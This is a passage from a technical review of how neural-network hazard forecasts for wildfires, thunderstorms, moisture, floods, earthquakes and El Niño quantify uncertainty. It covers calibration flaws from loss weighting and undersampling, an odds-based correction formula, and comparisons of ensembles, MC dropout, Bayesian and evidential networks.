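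The likely cause is the training loss, which gives extra weight to the rare fire pixels. If 1% of pixels burn and each counts 99 times as much as a non-fire pixel, the loss is lowest when the network gives an average pixel a 50% chance of burning. Chakravarty drew the predicted fire edge where the probability reached 95%, which also suggests that the outputs were far too high. Since all ensemble members share this fault, recalibration would probably have changed these scores far more than the choice among the three methods. The study has no calibration score for a single deterministic network, so it does not show whether any of the three methods improved on one.

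Chakravarty's best-known result is that uncertainty forms "buffer zones" of 20 to 60 metres around the predicted fire edge, which emergency planners could use directly. However, these zones are much narrower than a single pixel, which is 375 metres wide. The distances also measure the gap between the predicted and actual edges, without using the uncertainty estimates. The units may be wrong, since one example fire reportedly covers 5.2 acres, while a single pixel covers about 35. If the calculation assumed 10-metre pixels, the size in some satellite images, the most common gap of 32 metres would be about three pixels, or 1.2 kilometres at the actual pixel size.

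### Funk's reply

Funk (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Wildfire Spread Prediction*, objected to the buffer zones because distances smaller than a pixel are hard to interpret. On the same data, Funk found a typical distance of 1.4 kilometres, or nearly four pixels, between the predicted and the actual edge. If that is the true error, an evacuation plan with a 60-metre margin would be badly wrong.

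Funk also argued that scores over a whole map mostly reflect the easy background far from the fire, and therefore counted only pixels within a chosen distance of the fire's actual position the next day. At a distance of 1.4 kilometres, an ensemble of three networks had a Brier score of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.558 for finding wrongly predicted pixels, which is barely better than chance.

Funk compared the three-member ensemble with a single "distilled" network that has one extra output. To build it, Funk froze the weights of the ensemble's middle member and trained the extra output to predict how much the three members disagree. The distilled network had an AUROC of 0.629 and a Brier score of 0.163, and it needs one run per forecast instead of three. The ensemble was better at finding errors only within 750 metres (two pixels) of the fire.

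Surprisingly, the distilled network beat the ensemble it copies, and the design of the test may partly explain why. Funk scored both uncertainty maps on the mistakes of the middle member. The distilled network is built on that same member, while the ensemble's disagreement also reflects the other two. The spread of only three members is also a very rough estimate, which the distilled network may have smoothed. In addition, the three networks are not a standard deep ensemble, whose members share the same training data. Funk used networks trained by other researchers, and for each test year the three members had learned from different pairs of the remaining three years. The result is fair evidence against an ensemble of three, but we can infer little from it about an ensemble of ten.

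The labels in WildfireSpreadTS limit what any method can achieve on it. Ettahri, Radi Abdelwahed and colleagues (2026) point out in *DailyWildfireCAN* that the target is the next day's satellite detections of active fire, not the area that burned. A pixel that burns out between two satellite passes can be labelled "no fire". Their data set covers 2,440 Canadian fires on a 90-metre grid and uses the newly burned area as its target. Their main metrics are precision, recall and the area under the precision-recall curve, none of which measures calibration.

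### Shortcuts in the scoring

Some high scores for predicting fire spread come from how the test is set up. In *FireSenseNet*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of two shortcuts on Next-Day Wildfire Spread, another American data set, with pixels one kilometre wide. One shortcut includes today's fire in the map the network must predict, so the network scores points by copying its input. The other relabels pixels of unknown status as "no fire". Together they raised the F1 score of Han and colleagues' own network from 0.418 to 0.603, and that of a Transformer from 0.350 to 0.525.

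Han and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and kept the one with the best F1 on the test set, which a forecaster could not do in advance. They also describe the uncertainty maps from 20 runs of MC dropout as "calibrated" without reporting any calibration score. Their training makes good calibration unlikely. To stabilize it, they replaced the label 0 for non-fire pixels with random values between 0.01 and 0.03, although fewer than 1% of pixels burn. A network that learned these labels perfectly would give a fire probability of at least 1% to pixels that never burn. One part of the loss also gives fire pixels triple weight, which pushes probabilities up further. The maps show high uncertainty along the edges of fires, but a network with no uncertainty estimate would also give middling probabilities there.

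### Which method wins

The three methods ranked differently in the two studies that compare them all. On the Mediterranean samples, Bayes by Backprop had the best calibration, and MC dropout with noisy logits was better calibrated than either ensemble. On the American spread maps, the ensemble came first on all three scores, followed by Bayes by Backprop and then MC dropout. Funk then found that a single network with an extra output could match a small ensemble on calibration and detect errors better.

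The size of the networks may account for some of this. Bayes by Backprop tends to work on small networks and become hard to train on large ones, as Ovadia and colleagues saw with images, and the Mediterranean network is a tenth the size of the other. The studies also set up their comparisons differently. Chakravarty left dropout on inside each ensemble member, while Kondylatos and colleagues used ordinary members, and the two studies weighted their losses by different rules.

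The test year affects the scores more than any of these choices. In Funk's results, the ensemble's average precision, a score much like AUPRC, was 0.37 on the fires of 2019 and 0.60 on those of 2021, while the two methods never differed by more than 0.02 in the same year. The Mediterranean ranking is based on two fire seasons and one training run per method, and a third season could plausibly reverse it.

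Newer studies often skip this comparison and use diffusion models, as Yu and colleagues did for simulated fires. In *Probabilistic forecasting of wildfire ignitions and intensity at sub-kilometre scale*, Bai, Athanasiou and colleagues (2026) describe a diffusion model they are training to forecast where satellites will detect fire the next day and how intense it will be. They report that it places ignitions better than simpler statistical and convolutional models, but the results are preliminary and they give no figures.

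## Turning model scores into real fire probabilities

A third of the samples used to train the Mediterranean networks are fires, and Kondylatos and colleagues measured calibration on data with the same proportion. In the real landscape, about five cell-days in ten million have a fire. A network can therefore match the frequencies in its test set almost perfectly and still overstate the probability of fire by a factor of several hundred thousand when a fire service runs it on every cell. If the developers chose the training samples in a simple enough way, one line of algebra converts the network's score $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, into the real probability of fire $p$.

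### Why developers change the mix

The full Mesogeos grid has about 50 billion cell-days and needs about 3.2 terabytes of memory. With random training batches of 256 cell-days, only about one batch in 8,000 would contain a fire. Undersampling avoids this by keeping all the fires and a small share of the non-fires. Some developers keep equal numbers of each. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Foundations Embeddings for Wildfire Susceptibility Mapping* (2026), for example, uses 18,140 cells with fires in the Australian state of Victoria and as many without, although only about 8% of the state's cells had a fire.

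Developers can also keep all the data and either count each fire several times in the loss or add artificial fires. SMOTE, a popular method, creates them by interpolating between real ones.

There is only weak evidence that balancing the data keeps a model from ignoring rare events, though many developers do it for that reason. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, describes a test of 1,566 medical prediction models in which random resampling generally did not improve the ranking of patients and led the models to overestimate risks. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review reports a calibration measure. A developer who wants more alarms can lower the threshold instead. Saving computation is a better reason to undersample, but undersampling still leaves the scores too high. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Wildfire Risk Prediction*, a survey of deep learning methods, call such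 scores "pseudo-probabilities" and warn that resampling can change them significantly.

### Deriving the correction

Take $N$ cell-days with the same inputs, of which a share $p$ burn. The developer keeps all $Np$ fires and keeps each non-fire with probability $\beta$, which leaves about $\beta N(1-p)$ non-fires. The share of fires in what remains is

$$s = \frac{p}{p + \beta(1-p)}.$$

Log loss is lowest at the observed frequency, so training pushes the network's output towards this $s$. Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

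$$p = \frac{\beta s}{\beta s - s + 1}.$$

If the developer instead keeps every cell-day and counts each fire $w$ times in the loss, the best output, as shown earlier, is $wp/(wp + 1 - p)$. Dividing the top and bottom by $w$ gives

$$s = \frac{p}{p + \frac{1}{w}(1-p)},$$

which is the undersampling formula with $\beta = 1/w$. A developer who does both should use $\beta/w$. The fire-spread networks in the last section had weighted losses of this sort. With the weight of 99 used there as an illustration, a pixel with a score of 0.95 has a real chance of burning of only about 16%.

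The correction is easier to understand in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The correction multiplies every cell's odds by the same constant, so the order of the cells stays the same. A service that only wants to know which cells are in most danger can skip it, but a service that compares probabilities with a cost-loss ratio needs it.

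*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested tree-based models on five data sets and found that the correction formula works after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial events also change what a typical event looks like.

### The Mediterranean numbers

The Mediterranean sample has two non-fires per fire, while the landscape has about two million per fire, so $\beta$ is about one in a million. The table compares this with two milder cases.

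| Score | One non-event in 10 kept | One in 100 kept | One in a million kept (Mediterranean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.1 in a million |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 1 in a million |
| 0.9 | 47% | 8.3% | 9 in a million |
| 0.99 | 91% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 1 in 1,000 |

Small probabilities can still be useful. A cell with a score of 0.99 is about 200 times as dangerous as the average cell. In a district of 1,000 such cells, the expected number of fires is about 0.1, which is enough to justify the standby crew in the earlier example, where the threshold was 5%. If all the scores were 0.9, the expected number would be 0.009, which is too low to justify the crew.

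Scores of 0.9 and 0.99 look close on a reliability diagram, but the real fire probability is about eleven times higher at 0.99. If a network outputs 0.99 where 0.98 would be right, it overstates the real probability by a factor of two, yet this adds at most 0.01 to the expected calibration error. The best Bayesian network in the Mediterranean test had a calibration error of 0.010, so its probabilities for the most dangerous cells could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

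That network also flagged about 13% of the non-fires in the test set as fires. If it flagged the same share of non-fires across the whole landscape, a fire would start in only about one flagged cell in 330,000.

### Why the formula is only approximate there

The derivation holds only if every non-fire has the same chance of being kept, whatever its inputs. Kondylatos and colleagues instead matched non-fires to fires by land cover and excluded any within 62 kilometres of a fire on the same day.

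Suppose forest makes up 10% of the land and has 40% of the fires. Matching puts 40% of the sampled non-fires in forest, so the developer keeps forest non-fires at four times the average rate. The network cannot learn from land cover alone that forests burn more often, because forest now has the same share of fires and non-fires in the sample. Correcting with a single $\beta$ would make the forest probabilities four times too low and those for other land 1.5 times too high.

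The 62-kilometre rule probably has the opposite effect on dangerous days. It excludes many hot, dry cells that did not burn, so the training data contain too few of them. If the sample keeps non-fires in such weather at half the usual rate, the corrected probabilities for that weather will be twice as high as they should be. The loss weights add another error because they grow with burned area, so no single $w$ fits all conditions.

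Even the base rate is uncertain. The figure of five in ten million matches the mistaken count of 25,722 fires divided by all the cell-days in the grid. The correct count of 8,574 gives 1.7 in ten million. But the grid includes the sea, which cannot burn. If half the grid is land, the rate on land is about 3.4 in ten million, and every probability in the last column of the table should be about a third lower. These rates cover only fires that burned more than 30 hectares, so a service that cares about smaller fires needs a higher base rate.

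Developers could remove part of the error by calculating a separate $\beta$ for each type of land cover from the numbers of non-fires kept and available.

Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, point out that the data partly violate the formula's condition. They found the opposite base-rate problem when they asked large language models for fire probabilities on 386 Mesogeos samples, about a third of them fires. GPT-6 Astra's probabilities were too low. It gave 355 samples a probability of 10% or less, and 29% of those burned, possibly because real fires are rare and the prompt did not mention the artificial mix. Multiplying each model's odds by a constant reduced the calibration errors of the four proprietary models from 0.119–0.279 to 0.050–0.116. Adding the sample's fire rate to the prompt reduced GPT-6 Astra's error from 0.279 to 0.025. Both remedies used the test sample's own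 fire rate, which a real forecaster would not know in advance.

### A heatwave model that met the condition

In *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks*, Miloshevich, Cozian and colleagues (2023) applied the correction to networks trained on 8,000 years of simulated climate. They counted a summer day as the start of a heatwave if the average temperature over France for the next two weeks was in the top 5%. They kept all the heatwave starts and a tenth of the other days, chosen purely at random, so the formula's condition held.

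About 34% of their training days were heatwaves, almost the same share as fires in the Mediterranean sample. But $\beta$ was 0.1 instead of one in a million, so a score of 0.5 meant a 9% chance of a heatwave. The size of the correction therefore depends on the mix in the real world as well as the mix in the training data.

The researchers tested the corrected probabilities on years with no days removed, comparing their log loss with that of a constant 5% forecast. This test reveals a missing correction, because a network that forecast 34% every day would have a log loss of about 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the constant 5%. The corrected networks beat the constant forecast up to 15 days ahead when they used air-pressure patterns, and further ahead when they used soil moisture. Undersampling cut memory use about tenfold without a significant loss of skill.

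The conditions were unusually good. The networks trained on about 31,000 heatwave days from a simulated climate with no warming trend, and networks trained on only 100 years of data did much worse. The team also chose a fairly shallow network because very deep ones can be overconfident. The study shows that the correction can work for neural networks when developers sample non-events at random and have enough events, but few real hazard records come close to these conditions.

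### When the model itself is wrong

The correction assumes that the score is the correct probability for the mix of fires and non-fires the model was trained on. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, examined what happens when it is not, using data on fires started by people in the Lac La Biche region of Alberta, Canada. Their cells were 10 kilometres wide, and 0.06% of the cell-days in the training data had a fire. The researchers trained random forests of 500 trees on the years 1996 to 2011, keeping between 1% and 10% of the non-fires, and applied the correction. They then summed the corrected probabilities for 2012 to 2016 to get the expected number of fires.

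The largest predicted total number of fires was more than 40% above the smallest, though the totals would have been about the same under all settings if the method had worked. The total rose with the share of non-fires kept and with the number of variables each tree could consider at each branch. With only 0.1% of the non-fires kept, some versions predicted more than twice as many fires as occurred. A manager who used these totals to plan crews would get a different budget from each version.

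A simulation showed that much of the difference arose because the correction magnifies gaps between high scores. Two random forests had almost the same average score before the correction, but one gave slightly more extreme scores, with a maximum of 0.984 against 0.952 for the other. With 3% of non-events kept, the correction turned these maximums into 0.649 and 0.373, and the first forest's average forecast became 4.9% higher than the second's. An error that hardly matters on the balanced data can therefore matter a lot after the correction.

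The 40% range is not an estimate for neural networks, because random forests have faults of their own. In the simulations, single trees overstated the frequency of rare events by up to 23%. But the magnification comes from the formula, so it also applies to neural networks, which are often overconfident near 0 and 1.

### Fitting the correction to data

In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, another paper from 2024, Phelps and colleagues tested methods that learn the correction from records with the natural mix of events and non-events. Platt scaling in its original form fits

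$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s,$$

where $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are fitted numbers. They proved that this cannot calibrate a model that is perfect on undersampled data, because the exact correction is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\beta + \log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The right-hand side is linear in the log odds of the score, not in the score $s$ itself. The version of Platt scaling described earlier, which replaces $s$ with its log odds, can therefore reproduce the correction exactly. It can also reduce overconfidence by fitting a slope below 1.

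The researchers compared the methods on simulated events with known probabilities. When the event rate was 2.1% and the model pushed its scores towards 0 and 1, the formula's probabilities were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, more than the event rate. Platt scaling on the log odds was off by 0.11 points, and a version that also allowed a smooth curve was off by 0.05. The formula was exact for a perfect model.

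They also tried a small neural network on forest-cover records, of which 7% were events, keeping a tenth of the non-events for training. The methods differed much less here, with Brier scores of 0.0227 for Platt scaling on the log odds, 0.0228 for the formula and 0.0245 for the original Platt scaling. This is only one network on one data set, but it suggests the formula can be adequate for a reasonably well-calibrated network.

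The flexible curve needs more events than many hazard records contain. With 100,000 calibration records containing about 220 events (a rate of 0.2%), its average error on the overconfident model was more than twice that of the straight line. For the Mediterranean, a developer could fit the straight line to the 754 fires of 2020 and a simple random sample of that year's non-fires, weighting each sampled non-fire by the number of non-fires it represents.

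### Why averaging does not remove the error

Undersampling raises the scores of every ensemble member and every Bayesian weight sample, so averaging them does not remove the error. Suppose five members give a cell scores of 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. Their average is 0.90, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Correcting for undersampling turns the five scores into probabilities between 6 and 19 in a million. The average score is about 100,000 times too high, and this error cannot be detected from the spread of the scores.

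Averaging the ensemble members' scores before correcting them adds another error. If two members give scores of 0.5 and 0.99, their corrected probabilities are 1 and 99 in a million, which average 50 in a million. This is the right forecast if each member is equally likely to be right. Averaging the scores first gives 0.745, which the formula turns into 2.9 in a million, about 17 times lower. When the members disagree, a fire service therefore cannot recover the right probability from the published average alone and needs each member's score.

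The correction also changes which forecasts look uncertain. Suppose two members give cell A scores of 0.4 and 0.6, and cell B scores of 0.98 and 0.995. The scores for A are much further apart, so a discard test based on them would remove A first. The corrected probabilities are 0.7 and 1.5 in a million for A, and 49 and 199 in a million for B. These differ by a factor of about two for A and about four for B, and B is far more likely to burn. Uncertainty maps based on uncorrected scores can therefore highlight the wrong cells.

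### Testing on an untouched season

A sound test would hold out a whole season from every earlier step, including training, tuning and the choice of $\beta$. The developer would then run the network on every land cell and day of that season and correct the scores. If that takes too much computing, a simple random sample of one in 1,000 non-fires would be enough, with each counted 1,000 times. Mesogeos has about three billion cell-days a year, so the sample would contain about three million.

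The sum of the probabilities should be close to the number of fires, as in the Alberta test. That is not enough, because too many forecast fires in one region can offset too few in another. The developer should also sort the cell-days by forecast probability and divide them into groups with equal expected numbers of fires. With about 685 fires in a season, ten groups would have about 68 each. Chance would move each count by about 12%, and by more if fires cluster in a few heatwaves, so the test could reveal a twofold error in the most dangerous group but not a 10% error. The model should also have a lower log loss than a forecast that uses only the long-run fire frequency for each region and month.

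Such a test would show whether a network forecasts more fires in bad years, which the Mediterranean test set cannot do. According to the counts in the 2023 paper that introduced Mesogeos, Kondylatos and colleagues had an average of 461 fires a year for training, 754 in 2020 and about 685 a year in 2021 and 2022. Part of the rise may be due to records missing for some countries in some years. But the sample has exactly two non-fires for every fire in all three periods, so a network that missed the whole increase could still appear perfectly calibrated.

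## Retrospective tests on storms, floods, earthquakes and El Niño

The Mediterranean data contain only 8,574 fires, too few to determine which method forecasts best. New thunderstorms are much more common. Fan and colleagues trained and tested their networks on about 55,000 of them over the American Great Plains, comparing all three families of methods from the fire studies.

### New thunderstorms up to an hour ahead

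Fan and colleagues trained neural networks to predict whether a storm would form in a 48-kilometre square, using infrared satellite images of that square. They trained separate networks for each lead time from 10 to 60 minutes. A storm counted as new if radar showed a strong echo, with none that strong within 15 kilometres in the previous 11 minutes or within 5 kilometres in the previous half hour. The researchers used 64,397 squares from June and July 2020 for training and validation and 30,221 from June 2021 for testing.

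One study compared a single deterministic network with five alternatives: MC dropout, a plain Bayesian network with independent Gaussian weights, a Bayesian network with MOPED priors, a deep ensemble, and a deep ensemble with dropout left on. Each alternative averaged 100 networks or samples. For forecasts ten minutes ahead, all five beat the single network on the Brier skill score. The ensemble with dropout scored highest, followed by the ordinary ensemble, and the other three had similar scores.

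The ensemble with dropout had the highest skill score at every lead time, 8% to 20% higher than the single network's. Dropout mainly improved reliability, for both the single network and the ensemble. Training separate networks improved resolution, so the ensemble was better at telling squares with storms from squares without them.

The plain Bayesian network scored below the single network at every lead time beyond ten minutes, mainly because its resolution fell. Fan and colleagues had tuned its settings for the ten-minute forecasts and reused them for the others. The plain Bayesian network also needed many more passes through the training data than the MOPED network, which finished within ten. The result is good evidence that plain Bayesian networks are hard to train, but weaker evidence that they would still score below a single network after equal tuning.

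One month of testing does not settle the full ranking of the methods. The single network scored higher than MOPED on the 2020 validation data but lower on the 2021 test data. At 30 and 60 minutes, the ensemble with dropout did worse than the single network in parts of the region, especially central Nebraska. Fan and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling the test squares 1,000 times. If they resampled squares one at a time, the intervals are probably too narrow, because storms on the same afternoon share the same weather.

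Fan and colleagues also describe the uncertainty of the ensembles and the MOPED network as well calibrated, because the error fell as they discarded uncertain forecasts. That test checks only whether the uncertainty ranks forecasts correctly by error. They also plotted the Brier score against the variance of the members' forecasts, with the diagonal as the target, but even an ideal ensemble would miss that target for a yes-or-no event.

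### False alarms in clear skies

About 58% of the squares had a new storm, so the networks' probabilities are too high for ordinary weather, as with the fire samples. The networks were also trained on few examples of quiet weather far from any storm, because about 91% of the squares without storms were the nearest neighbours of squares with storms. The other squares without storms, roughly 3,600 of the 94,618 squares in total, came from random places on the Great Plains.

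Fan and colleagues then applied the networks to whole maps. In South Dakota on 28 June 2021, two isolated storms formed in clear air. For one of them, both ensembles gave a probability above 60%, while the single network and the MOPED network gave less than 30%. But the ensembles also gave high probabilities to other clear areas where no storm formed, and the single network and the MOPED network did better there.

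The ordinary ensemble's members disagreed more in some of these areas, which gave a partial warning, but their average probability was still too high. A second map showed a similar failure under anvil clouds, the spreading tops of older storms, where every method gave false alarms. Two maps are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that a model can score well on selected squares and still map the hazard poorly.

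### Moisture profiles and storms over Taiwan

Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues (2023) ran two comparisons on weather data in *Creating and evaluating uncertainty estimates with neural networks for environmental-science applications*. In one, networks used satellite data and a first guess from a weather model to estimate the dewpoint, a measure of moisture, at 256 heights above the central United States. Weather balloons provided the true values.

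Two of the networks output the parameters of a distribution, one a normal distribution and the other a more flexible shape that can be skewed. A third network had 60 outputs, and the researchers trained them together on the CRPS so that they would spread like real outcomes. The fourth was trained on squared error and used MC dropout with 60 runs.

| Method | Error of the mean (°C) | Spread-skill ratio | CRPS (°C) |
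|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 4.97 | 0.91 | 2.52 |
| Flexible distribution | 5.16 | 0.98 | 2.62 |
| 60 outputs trained on CRPS | 4.89 | 0.88 | 2.38 |
| MC dropout with squared error | 4.92 | 0.17 | 3.07 |

The average forecasts were almost equally accurate, but the spread of the dropout runs was only about a sixth of the error. Varying the dropout rate from 0.01 to 0.5 made little difference. Like the squared-error ensemble in the biomass study, the dropout runs left out the scatter of real values around the average.

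The flexible distribution had the best spread but the worst average error, and it ranked third on CRPS. A forecaster choosing by spread-skill ratio would therefore pick a different network from one choosing by CRPS.

In the other comparison, Haynes and colleagues forecast thunderstorms over Taiwan one hour ahead, for pixels about 1.25 kilometres wide. Only 0.75% of pixels had a storm, so the data were much closer to the natural mix of events and non-events than those of Fan and colleagues. They trained 125 networks with different MC dropout rates and 90 with quantile regression, which predicts chosen percentiles of the outcome. They found that all 125 dropout networks were overconfident and all 90 quantile networks were underconfident. The dropout result is doubtful because it came from comparing spread with error, which makes even ideal yes-or-no forecasts look overconfident.

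The best quantile network had a better spread-skill result than dropout, with an average gap between spread and error of 0.027 against 0.037, but dropout had the better CRPS, at 0.020 against 0.034. Higher dropout rates improved the uncertainty estimates but made the average forecasts worse.

In a discard test, Haynes and colleagues removed the most uncertain tenth of the dropout forecasts. The frequency of storms among the rest fell from 0.8% to 0.2%, so roughly three-quarters of the storm pixels had been discarded.

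Haynes and colleagues knew of no application in atmospheric science where MC dropout had beaten another uncertainty method, but in the later thunderstorm study it beat the plain Bayesian network at lead times beyond ten minutes.

### Networks that output their own evidence

Schreck, Gagne and colleagues (2023), in *Evidential Deep Learning*, tested a cheaper alternative to running many networks. An evidential network is a single network that outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each possible outcome, a little like a count of similar past cases. With $K$ outcomes, the probabilities and the overall uncertainty $u$ are

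$$p_k = \frac{e_k+1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1).$$

Suppose the outcomes are rain, snow, sleet and freezing rain. Evidence of 6 for snow and none for the others gives snow a probability of 70% with $u = 0.4$. Evidence of 69 for snow and 9 for each of the others also gives 70%, but $u$ falls to 0.04. In principle, $u$ can therefore distinguish a fire probability based on 25 similar days from one based on 5,000.

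Schreck and colleagues trained an evidential neural network to predict the type of winter precipitation from temperature, moisture and wind at different heights, using observations that members of the public had reported through a phone app. The network was about as well calibrated as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on rain and snow and slightly worse on sleet and freezing rain. In a discard test, it performed almost the same as 100 dropout runs, though it needed only one run per forecast.

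The method worked less well for numerical predictions. The researchers estimated wind drag and two kinds of heat flow at a Dutch measuring site, using data from 2003 to 2017. The training loss includes a term that penalizes confident errors, whose strength $\lambda$ the developer chooses. Each quantity needed its own network and its own $\lambda$, and none reached perfect calibration. A few uncertainty estimates were physically unrealistic.

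The split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depended on the method. Most of the uncertainty was epistemic in the evidential networks but aleatoric in ensembles of 20 networks trained on the same data. A fairly small change in $\lambda$ could reverse which of the two heat flows appeared more uncertain. This fits the theoretical argument of Bengs and colleagues about such penalties.

Schreck and colleagues trained the precipitation network on a weather model's best estimate of current conditions. They warn that if a service used forecasts as inputs instead, as it would in daily forecasting, those inputs would contain extra errors and the network's estimates of epistemic uncertainty would be too low.

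### Rivers, rain and wet soil

Flood forecasters care about the upper end of the range of possible river flows. In 2022, Klotz and colleagues set up a benchmark for forecasts of this range, using 531 river basins in the United States, and compared MC dropout with three mixture density networks. Some of the networks used asymmetric Laplace distributions, whose two tails can have different lengths. This suits rivers, because flow after heavy rain can be far above its most likely value but cannot fall below zero.

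The mixture networks gave the better uncertainty estimates. Haynes and colleagues cite the study as evidence that MC dropout describes aleatoric uncertainty poorly. But a mixture network, like any single deterministic network, does not show how well its training data cover a record-breaking storm.

Later flood studies have often measured something other than calibration. In 2024, Nearing and colleagues at Google tested a global flood model on records from thousands of river gauges. They described its forecasts as reliable, but they measured reliability by precision and recall for floods of a given rarity.

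Soil moisture affects floods because wet soil absorbs less rain. *Evaluating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties of time series deep learning models* (2019) estimates the uncertainty of soil moisture predictions by adding the variance across MC dropout runs, which is the epistemic part, to the noise variance that the network predicts. The researchers trained on one year of data, chose a single dropout rate so that the total matched the size of the actual errors in the second year, and tested on the third. This is a sensible way to get the total right, but it sets the epistemic part to whatever error the noise estimate leaves unexplained. If the typical error is 0.040 and the network estimates the noise at 0.032, the dropout spread has to be 0.024. If the network had estimated the noise at 0.040, the best dropout spread would be zero, even if the network had seen very little data.

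*Uncertainty-aware segmentation for rainfall prediction post processing* (2024) applies MC dropout and a deep ensemble to networks that correct rainfall forecasts, and adds a method based on stochastic differential equations. It treats the layers of a network as steps in time. At each step, one small network moves the internal values along and another sets how much random noise to add:

$$dx = f(x;\theta_f)\,dt + g(x;\theta_g)\,dW.$$

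Here $dW$ is the random noise, and training increases $g$ for inputs outside the training data. This requires examples of unfamiliar inputs. For floods, the useful examples would be rainfall patterns heavier than any on record, which developers don't have.

### The size and location of an earthquake

Most neural networks for earthquakes estimate the location and magnitude of an earthquake that has already begun, rather than predicting whether one will happen. They use the first seismic waves, so that a warning can reach more distant places before the strongest shaking.

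In 2020, Mousavi and Beroza estimated earthquake locations from the recordings of a single station, using Bayesian networks that report both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Their estimates of the distance to the earthquake had an average error of 0.23 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 5.42 kilometres. These figures describe accuracy, but researchers could test the stated uncertainties with the binned comparison of predicted and actual errors that Wibbeke and colleagues favoured.

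In 2021, Münchmeyer and colleagues introduced a Transformer that combines recordings of an earthquake from any number of stations and outputs a probability distribution for its magnitude and location. They tested it on large data sets from three regions. Location estimates were precise where the training data included many earthquakes and much worse elsewhere. The network also systematically underestimated the largest magnitudes, but adding earthquakes from other regions to the training data reduced this error.

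A well-calibrated network can still underestimate large earthquakes. If the first few seconds of shaking look identical for ten earthquakes of magnitude 6 and one of magnitude 7, the best estimate of the average is 6.09 for all eleven, which is far too low for the largest. A calibrated network would give each a 9% chance of reaching magnitude 7, which is correct because one in eleven does. Researchers have to check calibration by grouping earthquakes by forecast probability, because grouping them by eventual magnitude makes even an ideal forecaster look biased.

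But the improvement from training on foreign earthquakes suggests that a lack of data caused part of the error in this case, and ensemble members trained on the same regional records would probably all share that error.

### El Niño in a warmer climate

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that changes the odds of floods, droughts and storms around the world. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) tested deep ensembles on El Niño forecasts using simulated climate data, which include the long records and future conditions that real hazard data lack. The networks used three months of data on sea temperature, ocean heat and wind to predict the state of the Pacific in each of the next 24 months. The four possible states were equally common and ranged from strong La Niña (the cool phase) to strong El Niño.

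McAfee and Barnes used repeated runs of one climate model covering 1850 to 2100. They trained on 20 runs, validated on five and tested on 25 others. They built three ensembles of 100 networks each, with training data that started in 1850 and ended in 1949, 2024 or 2098. The ensembles therefore learned from about 2,000, 3,500 and 5,000 simulated years, respectively.

Averaged over all lead times, each ensemble was more accurate than any of its members on test data from 1850 to 1949. Most of the gain came from the first 10 to 20 networks. But the ensembles had a higher expected calibration error than almost all of their members. The members were well calibrated, so averaging made the forecasts underconfident, as expected from theory. At lead times of up to a few months, the ensembles also had worse log loss and Brier scores than their best members.

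McAfee and Barnes corrected this by using a separate calibration temperature for each lead time, which brought the ensembles' calibration errors into the range of their members' errors and removed the deficit in the other scores.

### What disagreement revealed about the future

The researchers then tested the ensembles on later decades. They had subtracted each month's average across all 100 climate model runs from the inputs, which removes most of the overall warming but left a change in variability. For example, sea temperatures in the eastern Pacific varied more in the warmer climate.

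The forecasts of all three ensembles got worse from around the early to mid-21st century, and disagreement between members began to rise around 2040. Both effects were larger for the ensembles trained only on data up to 1949 or 2024. The members disagreed more when conditions were less familiar, as forecasters hope they will.

McAfee and Barnes measured aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of the members' forecasts. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, this entropy fell slightly as the forecasts got worse, so someone relying on a single network's entropy would have been slightly more confident in its less accurate forecasts.

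Disagreement also did not indicate how large the errors would be. It rose by similar amounts whatever state the Pacific started in, but the forecasts deteriorated most when they started from La Niña. It grew most at short lead times, whereas the largest relative increase in log loss came at about five to ten months. Forecasters can therefore use disagreement as a sign that conditions have changed, but not to judge which forecasts to distrust most.

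The two kinds of uncertainty were also less closely linked than in the fire study, where they mostly rose and fell together. Here their correlation was positive for the first months and negative for the longest lead times. This is partly due to the formulas, because when every member already gives each state a probability close to 25%, a further rise in entropy moves the forecasts even closer to 25%, so the members disagree less.

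The test was easier than real forecasting in two ways. The training and test data came from the same climate model, so the networks did not have to cope with a model's errors in representing the Pacific. Real forecasters also have only one history of the Pacific, so they cannot separate warming from natural swings by subtracting the average of 100 alternative histories. Hazard networks usually take in raw temperatures, so they would have to handle warming and natural swings together.

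### Why the winners differ

The table lists these comparisons alongside the two wildfire studies that tested all three families of methods. It omits the earthquake studies because they mainly report errors in location and magnitude.

| Hazard or quantity | Data | Methods | Measure of calibration | Best calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire outbreak (Kondylatos and colleagues) | 25,722 samples, a third of them fires | Single network, MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop, 10 networks | Expected calibration error | Bayes by Backprop |
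| Wildfire spread (Chakravarty) | 607 American fires | MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop, deep ensemble | Expected calibration error | Ensemble, but worse than a constant 50% |
| New thunderstorms (Fan and colleagues) | 94,618 squares, 58% with storms | Single network and five alternatives with 100 members or samples | Reliability part of the Brier score | Ensemble with MC dropout |
| Thunderstorms over Taiwan (Haynes and colleagues) | Satellite maps, 0.75% of pixels with storms | MC dropout, quantile regression | Gap between spread and error | Quantile regression, though MC dropout had the better CRPS |
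| Dewpoint (Haynes and colleagues) | Balloon measurements, 2017 to 2020 | Two predicted distributions, 60 trained outputs, MC dropout | Spread-skill ratio | Flexible distribution |
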